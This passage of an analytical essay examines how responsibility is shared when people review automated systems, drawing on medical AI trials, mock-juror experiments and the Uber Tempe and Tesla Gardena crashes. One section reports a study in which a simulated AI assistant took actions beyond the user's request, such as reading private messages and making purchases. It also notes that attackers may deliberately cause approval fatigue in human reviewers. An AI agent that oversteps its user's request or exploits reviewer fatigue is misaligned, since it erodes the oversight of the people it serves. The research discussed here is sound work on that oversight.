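It would be harsh to blame these reviewers, even though they could overrule the AI and had the recordings. Someone who believes that an AI is right 96% of the time, and expects to be right less often themselves, has a good reason to defer to it. The researchers had given them that figure. A hospital that passes on such a figure and never checks whether it still holds deserves more of the blame than a doctor who trusts it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect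 a malfunction, because they can track results across many patients. Gaube and colleagues similarly treat a gradual decline in an AI system's performance as a matter for "systemic" oversight, separate from a radiologist's correction of one patient's report.

The physicians in the trial had no patient in front of them and little other clinical information, which made the AI's errors harder to catch than in ordinary practice. Other conditions made the errors easier to catch. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, which is an extreme fault, and the picture on the screen did not match the sound in those recordings.

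Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An expert who follows bad advice is therefore somewhat more to blame than a novice, but even the experts got most of these cases wrong.

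People who review the actions of AI agents also approve many that go beyond what the user asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. Another group decided only on the ten actions that an automated reviewer had escalated, which included all seven. They approved 46% of the seven, so people were no stricter when a much larger share of the actions they reviewed were bad.

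Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding the phone call, the group's approval rate drops to 32%. The remaining approvals include many actions that nobody had requested, and the session was too short for fatigue to explain much of this.

Over longer periods, fatigue probably matters more. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. In 80 of the 290 file reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue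 as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it on purpose. A company that knows about approval fatigue and still relies on hundreds of prompts cannot fairly put all the blame on a user who wrongly approves one.

### How one safeguard can weaken the other

People sometimes put less effort into a job when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. In Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring of an automated system with a partner made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, the partners did no better than one person. The effect disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance.

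The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected first. The robot marked every defect until the last quarter of the experiment, when it missed five. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

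Yet both groups searched about the same area, took about the same time, reported similar effort, and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's partners looked at the defects without really seeing them. The study was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but if the explanation is right, it is hard to blame these reviewers. Unlike in the magazine case, they made no choice we could blame them for. They went through the whole routine, believed they were trying hard, and had no obvious way to tell that their attention had dropped.

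A later study, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), is more encouraging. Participants searched images for rare targets, as radiologists do in breast screening. Second inspectors who could not see the first inspector's marks showed no sign of loafing. Those who could see the marks spent less time than the first inspectors, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs found more targets than single inspectors, whether or not the marks were visible. A second check therefore usually helps, but it may help much less than it would if the two checks were independent.

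Suppose the dose checker misses 5% of overdoses, and a pharmacist working without it misses 10%. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of overdoses get past both (0.05 × 0.10). If the pharmacist relaxes because the checker is there and now misses 40%, 2% get past both (0.05 × 0.40). The hospital still does better than it would with either safeguard alone, but four times as many patients receive an overdose as it expected.

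An alert pharmacist would have missed about 50 of those 200 overdoses anyway. They would have caught the other 150, so without further evidence there is a 75% chance that an alert pharmacist would have saved any particular patient. That is a good reason to call the inattention a cause of the injury. It is a weaker reason to blame the pharmacist, because the hospital introduced the checker and could have acted to limit its effect on people, by giving pharmacists individual feedback or hiding the checker's result from them. The heart-sound trial suggests that asking for the pharmacist's answer first is probably not enough if they can then change it to match the checker's.

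A poor checker can be worse than none. If it misses 30% of overdoses, and the pharmacist relaxes because of it and misses 40% of those, then 12% of all overdoses get through, compared with 10% for an alert pharmacist working alone.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person protects the technology. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) adds that blaming the operator also shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, some of whom may have been better able to prevent the accident.

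Blame can fall on the pharmacist without anyone planning it, because the pharmacist's name is on the order, while the committee's decision about the alarm limit is in the minutes of a meeting held two years ago.

Calling a reviewer a crumple zone does not settle whether they deserve blame. Crootof and colleagues think that a human with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision might legitimately be responsible and still serve as a crumple zone. A pharmacist who ignores a working stop button to read a magazine deserves blame, but the hospital may benefit from everyone's attention being on the pharmacist.

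Crootof and colleagues propose that governments regulate the whole human-machine system instead of just requiring a human somewhere in it. They think policymakers often fall into what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and forget that the combination has weaknesses of its own. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to first specify what the person is there to do. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains decisions needs insight into the machine but not the power to overrule it.

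Their examples include US railway rules, which require designers of automatic train-stopping systems to give the operator enough warning before they have to act, and timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later check them against experience. Under a similar rule, the hospital would have to record its assumption that the pharmacist catches 90% of the overdoses the checker misses, and might then discover that the true figure is 60%.

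A hospital could measure how often its pharmacists catch overdoses by planting fake ones that never reach a patient. Cymek notes that airport security inserts fake threat images into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. The hospital's results would also make blame fairer. If pharmacists on a ward catch 98% of the planted overdoses, one who misses a real overdose has to explain why. If they catch only 60%, the hospital has to explain why its pharmacists miss so many.

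Crootof and colleagues accept that heavy regulation of this kind may not be worth its cost where failures do not injure or kill anyone. Regulating the system also does not settle whether to blame a reviewer who was careless even though the system was well designed. Thompson's objection to blaming only the organisation applies here too.

### What reviewers still owe

One could reply to Elish that the pharmacist accepted the job, and that patients and colleagues relied on someone to watch the orders. The pharmacist still has a duty to take care when the work is dull or the machine is usually right.

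This reply succeeds when a careful person could have done the job and the reviewer chose not to try. The pharmacist with the magazine is one example. Another may be the safety driver in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, who was streaming a television show, according to police. Monotony makes the temptation understandable and perhaps reduces the blame, but it does not force anyone to give in.

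A reviewer should not be blamed for missing an error just because they agreed to do the job, if no careful person could have done it. Nobody can properly check 400 orders an hour, even if they agreed to. If patients relied on those checks, the hospital had made them a promise it could not keep.

A pharmacist who has too many orders to read can usually tell, and can ask for fewer or refuse to sign for the ones they have not read. A reviewer who keeps quiet and signs everything may deserve blame for doing so, even if nobody could have caught the particular error that injured the patient. If the reviewer complained and their manager told them to carry on, they have done most of what anyone could reasonably ask, and the manager knew about the danger and had more power to remove it.

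But reviewers can report only problems they notice. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial did not realise the AI was failing, and the students who worked after the robot thought they were searching well. A duty to speak up cannot cover such cases, so the organisation has to test for them.

The remote agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus, but that alone does not show that the agent deserves blame. Blame also depends on what the agent could see, how long they had to answer, and whether attentive agents usually get such questions right. Waymo could investigate the last point by showing the same footage to other agents.

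## Whom people blame when a person and a machine both fail

Most people who hear about an accident don't know how often an attentive reviewer would have made the same mistake, but they still blame someone, and some of them will serve on juries. Psychologists study these judgements by giving people short accounts of accidents and changing one detail at a time.

### A driver and a car that both fail to swerve

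The best-known experiments are in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020). Participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. A primary driver steers the car, and a secondary driver should step in if the first makes an error. Each can be a person or a machine. In the main version, the primary driver stays on course towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver does not swerve. Either driver alone could have prevented the death, so this is an either-suffices arrangement, and each failure would score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

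In the first study, 786 US residents recruited online rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the averages, rounded here:

| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Blame for the primary driver | Blame for the secondary driver |
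|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The person's rating hardly depends on whether the other driver is a person (74) or a machine (73 to 78), whereas in a moral crumple zone the person would absorb blame that belongs to the machine. The machine's rating falls from almost 70 when two machines share the driving to the mid-50s when one of the drivers is a person. A second study, with 779 participants, found the same pattern. A fully automated car scored 76 when it failed to swerve, but only 60 if a person was supposed to be supervising it.

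Participants were not lenient toward machines in general. In another version, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into a pedestrian. A machine secondary driver scored 84 and a human one scored 87.

The gap in blame between person and machine varies a lot. On a 100-point scale, it was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, 4 when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and 11 when the story looked like a newspaper article. The last study repeated the newspaper version with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults, and the gap fell to less than 3 points. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, and it ran in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups. But it is small, and this sample was the most like the general public.

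Nobody knows exactly why people blame the machine less than the person. Participants rated the two as about equally competent, so they were probably not excusing the machine for being a worse driver. Awad and colleagues mention the idea that a voluntary choice explains an event better than a physical cause does, but it is unclear whether people see an AI driver's decision as a voluntary choice or a physical cause.

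Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) got different results in *Who's to Blame?*, which reports three studies with 628 participants on accidents in driving, medicine and war. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, and blamed machines as much as humans. The results may differ because the person and the machine acted independently in these stories, whereas in Awad and colleagues' stories one had to watch the other. If so, Awad and colleagues' experiments are the better guide to how people would blame a pharmacist or a remote assistance agent, whose job is to supervise.

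When there is only one driver, people may even be harder on the machine. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 participants each read six stories about a driver's mistake, and those who read about machines assigned more blame than those who read about humans. (Awad and colleagues' second study found no such difference. A lone person and a lone machine each scored 76.)

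### Drivers who could hardly have taken over

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people to test whether people make allowances for a supervisor who had little chance of preventing a crash. In their story, a car that has driven itself without trouble for a long time meets a situation it cannot handle and signals the driver to take over at once. The driver fails to do so and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver was watching the road, using the entertainment system, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday.

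Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they did not assign the driver less of the responsibility. They judged a driver whose mind had wandered about as harshly as one who had chosen to read the news. In every version, they held the driver far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer, and they did not shift responsibility to either when the driver was less able to act.

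Many participants explained that the driver had agreed to supervise the car, or should have known from the manual what was expected. As with the pharmacist who accepted the job, this is a stronger reason to blame someone who reads the news at the wheel than someone whose mind wanders. The researchers had not told participants how hard it is to monitor a machine, and 201 of the 250 had never or rarely driven such a car. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held the driver less responsible. Perhaps more participants would have mentioned these limits if they had known the research on attention, but the researchers did not test this.

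### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

In a malpractice case, the AI's answer can become evidence for or against the person who had the final say. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 1,334 US adults a story about a radiologist being sued by a patient or the patient's family for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants answered a single question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*).

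The table shows how many said no, and so sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it calls clear | 34.0% | 56.4% |
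| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but is wrong about 50% of the scans it flags | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI also missed the abnormality, the radiologist did slightly better than with no AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that a shared miss neither helps nor harms the defence. That conclusion may be too strong, because each condition had only about 130 participants and the study could have missed a real difference of ten points. The study shows that a radiologist who overrules a correct AI is in a worse position than one who never had an AI.

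In every comparison, people blamed the radiologist less when told the AI's error rates, though the effect was smaller in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says this is because people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect" and have more sympathy for the radiologist once they learn that it doesn't.

This makes sense when the AI had found the bleed. If half of its alarms are false, a careful radiologist will sometimes overrule one, although an alarm that is right half the time is also a good reason to look again. It is less clear why a 1% error rate should help when both missed the bleed. Jurors may have reasoned that if such a good AI missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see. But a 1% error rate doesn't show that the AI is good. If only one scan in 100 contains a bleed, a program that called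 every scan clear would have the same error rate. To judge how hard the bleed was to see, jurors would need to know what share of actual bleeds the AI finds or, better, what share of radiologists would have spotted this one.

The same team then varied how the radiologist used the AI, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already displayed, 74.7% sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it.

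The jurors had some reason to be more lenient, because a radiologist who looks twice has taken more care. But answering before seeing the AI's result did not make physicians more accurate in the heart-sound trial. A hospital that adopts double reading could therefore lower its radiologists' legal risk without missing fewer bleeds.

### A nurse in, on or out of the loop

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a paper for a conference in Utrecht, examines how blame spreads through an organisation. In its scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

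The first experiment had 260 participants. One group read that the AI's decisions needed the nurse's approval (in the loop), another that the nurse intervened only when necessary (on the loop), and a third that the AI worked without human control once the hospital had switched it on (out of the loop). Ratings of the AI were about the same in all three groups. Ratings of the nurse were very similar in the first two groups, but differed from these by more than 1.39 standard deviations in the third. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also differed between the third group and the other two, by at least 0.73 standard deviations.

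Removing the nurse seems to move responsibility to the people who built and chose the system. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found a similar shift. When an AI was fully autonomous rather than supervised, participants held the supervisor less responsible and everyone else connected with the AI more responsible.

The similarity between "in" and "on" is relevant to choosing between an approval screen and a veto screen for the pharmacist. These participants seem to have cared mainly about whether the nurse had any role, and less about the distinction between acts and omissions that philosophers and lawyers have long debated.

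The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied the quality of the design. In the better version, the AI responded to the considerations the people involved would think decisive, and at least one person understood what it could and could not do. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven call these conditions "tracking" and "tracing". When the system failed to meet them, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. The paper calls this effect pronounced, but it accounts for about 2% of the variation in responsibility ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board, which most psychologists would call small.

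When the system was badly designed, participants held the managers more responsible but did not hold the nurse less responsible, even though bad design makes it harder for a nurse to catch an error. The total responsibility they assigned was therefore not fixed. It was closer to fixed in Meier and colleagues' third study, where more blame for one party went with less for the other.

### How reviewers see their own part

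The people in these experiments judged someone else, but in *Don't blame me*, the drone experiment mentioned earlier, Cedric Faas and colleagues asked 274 participants about themselves. Each watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and had seven seconds to choose what it should do. A simulated AI greyed out any of the six possible actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with four, two or one. They could also reject every option, but rarely did.

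Participants with only one option felt much less responsible for a crash than those with more. Having two options instead of six made no detectable difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not vary with the number of options, so the one-option group did not shift responsibility to the company that had removed their other choices.

In the last video, every action led to a crash, so participants with six options were as powerless to prevent it as those with one, much like John on the beach with sharks in the water. The higher ratings might suggest that people feel responsible when they seem to have a choice, even if the choice makes no difference. But participants with several options had also made more wrong decisions in the earlier videos, where a better choice would have saved the drone, so some of the responsibility they felt may have been for those crashes.

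The one-option group made the best decisions, because the AI left the right action available in every video except the last. Restricting reviewers to one option made the drones safer but left the reviewers less inclined to see the outcome as theirs, which poses a problem for designers. The researchers worry that a company might respond by offering several options of which only one is real.

Sharing a decision with a machine does not by itself seem to reduce how responsible people feel. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) used a version of the dictator game, in which participants decide how to divide money with someone who has no say. Participants made the decision jointly with either another person or a machine. The kind of partner had no effect on how responsible or guilty they felt.

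Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, compared how reviewers and people watching them judged the reviewers' responsibility. Sixty engineering students worked in pairs on a simulated factory inspection. One student accepted or rejected items with the help of an alert system, while the other sat behind and observed. Each pair used two systems. The more accurate one flagged 87% of defective items and wrongly flagged 13% of good ones. The other flagged 69% of defective items and 31% of good ones, which was about as good as the students could do unaided.

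To have something to compare the students' opinions with, Douer and Meyer calculated how much a person contributes beyond what the machine already supplies:

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X).

X is the person's action and Y is the machine's signal. The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain the action is, and H(X|Y) measures the uncertainty that remains once the signal is known. The score is 0 if the person always follows the machine and 1 if the person's actions have no connection with the signal. Suppose a dose checker flags half of all orders, and the pharmacist follows it 90% of the time, whether or not it flags the order. The score is then about 0.47, and it falls to about 0.14 if the pharmacist follows the checker 98% of the time.

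For someone who made the best possible use of the alerts, the formula gives a share of 12% with the accurate system and 69% with the less accurate one. Actors behaved roughly as it predicts, and both actors and observers saw that the person contributed less when the system was better. But actors tended to blame bad outcomes on the system rather than on their own limits, while observers took too little account of what the system could do when judging the actor's share. Douer and Meyer had earlier found that managers in a factory control room held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the formula would justify.

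However, the formula measures a person's causal contribution, not their fault. A pharmacist who copies the dose checker's answer while reading a magazine scores 0, and one who presses buttons at random scores 1. So the managers were wrong about how much the operators contributed, but we can't infer from this whether any operator was careless.

### What juries and companies might do

Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient with carmakers when a driver has also made a mistake, which would leave carmakers with too little reason to improve their cars. As a precedent, they cite the period before the 1960s, when US carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people blamed crashes on bad driving. They would prefer national safety rules.

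A gap of under 3 points in the representative sample only weakly supports that prediction. The participants also read just a few sentences, and they judged without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Bernstein's mock jurors were somewhat closer to a real jury because they had to give a verdict, but they too read only a summary. In the Florida case mentioned earlier, a real jury held both the driver and Tesla liable.

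The experiments may be a better guide to incentives, since people respond to the blame they expect. A carmaker would notice that the blame rating of its automated car fell from 76 to 60 when a person was supposed to be watching, even though that person failed to prevent the death. A company that cared only about its reputation would therefore want a human supervisor even if the supervisor were useless.

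Radiologists have a reason to accept the AI's alarms, because overruling a correct one looks very bad afterwards. If half of the alarms are false, accepting them all could lead to a lot of unnecessary treatment. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, which also suggests that following AI advice carries less legal risk than many doctors think. Awad and colleagues raise the worse possibility that drivers might learn not to correct a machine's mistake so that the blame stays with the machine.

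### Why the ratings do not settle who deserves blame

One could treat the participants' judgements as evidence about who really is to blame. Philosophers do something similar when they appeal to intuitions about Ada and Ben, and a few thousand people's reactions might seem better evidence than one philosopher's.

But some of these reactions rest on factual mistakes. People may blame a daydreaming driver because they wrongly think anyone can stay alert for hours by trying. Observers who underrate what an alert system contributes are also judging from a mistaken belief. It would be useful to know what these people think after they learn the facts, just as Bernstein's jurors learned the error rates.

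It is also unclear what the ratings measure. Awad and colleagues found no significant difference between ratings of blame and ratings of causation, and Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense. A participant who gives a car 57 out of 100 may think it deserves punishment, that its maker should pay, or only that it helped cause the death. Porter and colleagues draw their distinctions because one of these can be true without the others.

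None of these experiments tests the disagreement between Sartorio and Moore either. A test would need cases where both safeguards must work to prevent the harm, with a careless person as the second safeguard in one version and a jammed mechanism in the other. Awad and colleagues used cases where either safeguard alone could prevent the harm.

*In the loop, out of sync* argues that public opinion also matters because people may not respect rules that assign responsibility in ways they find arbitrary. This is a good reason for a hospital to explain its decisions. If it clears a nurse because almost nobody would have caught the error, the patient's family may suspect a cover-up unless the hospital can show them how often other nurses missed the same error.

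## Criminal charges against the person who was supposed to watch

The people in these experiments only had to give a rating. To convict a reviewer for doing nothing, a prosecutor must usually prove beyond reasonable doubt that the reviewer had a legal duty to act, that the failure to act caused the harm, and that the reviewer had a guilty state of mind.

### When doing nothing is a crime

In 1902 an English court convicted a railway gatekeeper called Pittwood of manslaughter. His job was to keep a gate shut when trains passed, but he went to lunch and forgot it was open. A train hit a hay cart on the line and a man died. Anyone walking past could have shut the gate, but only Pittwood had a duty to, because he had taken on the job. In *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, Simester (2017) says the complaint against Pittwood is that he failed to change the course of events, not that he changed it.

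Real cases often combine acts and omissions. Stark discusses a mother who put her baby in a bath, left the room to send a phone message and did not return in time to stop him from drowning. An English court convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter. People readily say she killed the child, but perhaps only because she had run the bath and put him in it. A safety driver who switches on a car's automated system and then looks away is in a similar position.

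Courts use the but-for test to decide whether an omission caused a death. In 1847 an English court tried a man called Dalloway, who had been driving a cart without holding the reins when a child ran in front of it and was killed. The jury could convict him only if using the reins would have saved the child.

Everyone dies eventually, so courts have also asked whether an omission shortened the victim's life. Simester thinks this test would count too many people as killers. Suppose a father does not fetch a doctor for a son with smallpox, and treatment would have given the boy one more day before the same disease killed him. Simester would say that the father did not cause the death, because treatment would not have interrupted the disease's progress towards it.

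A company might argue that its safety driver's failure to brake relieves it of responsibility. Simester rejects all such arguments, as the hospital example showed. Stark would allow some of them, for instance when a doctor deliberately lets a stabbed man die because they are enemies. But if a doctor merely forgets to give a poisoned patient the antidote, Stark would still hold the poisoner responsible, because distraction in hospitals is foreseeable. A bored safety driver's distraction is at least as foreseeable, so the company's argument would probably fail on either view.

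Ordinary carelessness is usually not enough for a homicide conviction. The prosecutor typically has to show recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, or gross negligence, which means falling far below the care a reasonable person would take. A pharmacist who reads an order carefully but overlooks a digit is neither reckless nor grossly negligent, though one who reads a magazine for an hour while unread orders go out to the wards may have been both.

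### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

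| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
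| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and a one-second pause in braking began |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alert sounded, and the car began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but the software discarded her previous positions whenever it changed her classification, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber also had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for people doing so.

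Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave no alert when the pause began, since Uber expected the operator to notice the danger and take over. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash entirely. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

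The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

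Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time it was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She took her eyes off the road about six seconds before the impact and looked back about one second before it. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators but seldom checked the recordings. It still caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before she crashed.

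The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault.

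### Which failures made a difference?

In a standard Volvo, either an attentive driver or the emergency braking can prevent a crash on its own. Uber had switched off the emergency braking, and the system that replaced it could not cope with someone crossing where Herzberg did. That left Vasquez as the only safeguard likely to work. She could see the road through the windscreen, so she did not depend on alerts. If she had, nobody could fairly have blamed her, because the alert came a fifth of a second before the impact.

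| What went wrong | If only this had been different | But-for cause of the crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez was not watching the road | She would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften it | Probably |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | The car would have avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations | Probably |
| Uber's software could not predict Herzberg's path | Uber's improved software braked more than four seconds before the impact in a simulation | Probably |
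| The software paused for a second | The car would still not have braked hard | Probably not |
| The software would not brake just to soften a crash | Hard braking would have started only 0.2 seconds before the impact | Probably not |
| Uber had removed the second operator | A second person might have seen Herzberg or kept Vasquez off her phone | Possibly |

Removing only the pause, which attracted a lot of criticism, would probably have achieved little. The car would have sounded its alert a second earlier, just before Vasquez looked up anyway. Like the pharmacist's failure and the stuck valve, the pause and the rule against braking to soften a crash were each enough to prevent hard braking while it could still help. If both had been absent, the car could have hit Herzberg more slowly. Whether she would then have survived is unknown.

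### Why Vasquez faced charges and Uber did not

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another Arizona county who was handling the case, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reports that Polk advised the police to investigate Vasquez further and have an expert determine what she should have seen and when. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, according to KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020).

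At the sentencing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady argued that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*).

Vasquez's lawyers set out a much longer case in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* (Kratter and Morrison). The grand jury had to decide whether her conduct was a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The lawyers complained that prosecutors let the grand jury compare her with someone driving an ordinary car, when it should have compared her with someone monitoring an automated car for hours.

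They have a point, because monitoring is harder to sustain than driving. Someone whose mind wandered after 40 uneventful minutes would have a good defence under their standard. But the standard is what a reasonable monitor would do, even if bored monitors often do less, and a reasonable monitor would not watch television. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That makes it worse that Uber did so little to prevent it, but only partly excuses her.

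Vasquez's lawyers had good reason to dispute what she was looking at. They said the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read Uber's messaging program on a work phone on her knee. Vasquez had earlier told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such use. If she was reading work messages, Herzberg was in just as much danger, but Vasquez was much less to blame, and Uber was more to blame for how it organised the work.

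Kratter and Morrison also argued that an attentive operator might still have hit Herzberg. She would have come into such an operator's view 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. By their subtraction, this left 1.8 seconds to notice her and react. (The NTSB's own figure of 1.9 seconds seems to come from a similar subtraction.)

This understates the time available. The car needed about 73 feet to brake to a stop, a distance it covered in about 1.1 seconds at full speed. It was 243 feet away when Herzberg came into view, so the operator could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking. Even slowing down might have been enough, since it would have given Herzberg, who was walking, more time to get clear. Still, the NTSB concluded only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and a jury would have needed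 more certainty than that to convict.

Finally, the lawyers said that Vasquez did not know Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking or that Uber's software did not account for jaywalkers. This matters for her state of mind, because someone who believes there is a second safeguard has less reason to think looking away is dangerous. But Uber had told its operators that they had to intervene in emergencies.

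A judge denied the motion, ABC15 reports. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had argued that a crash was "not a question of if but when" after Uber put her in the car alone, and had asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

Arizona defines endangerment as recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant caused a death, so no court decided whether Vasquez's inattention killed Herzberg. She was convicted of putting Herzberg at risk, much as a hospital might discipline a careless pharmacist even if no patient was harmed.

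### The Tesla driver in Gardena

Kevin Aziz Riad, by contrast, was convicted of causing deaths. On 29 December 2019 his Tesla left a freeway with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, ran a red light in Gardena, California, at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. According to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023), the case is believed to be the first US felony prosecution of a driver using a partially automated system.

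Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but a judge gave him two years of probation. The sentence also included 90 days of house arrest, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla 'Autopilot' crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*.

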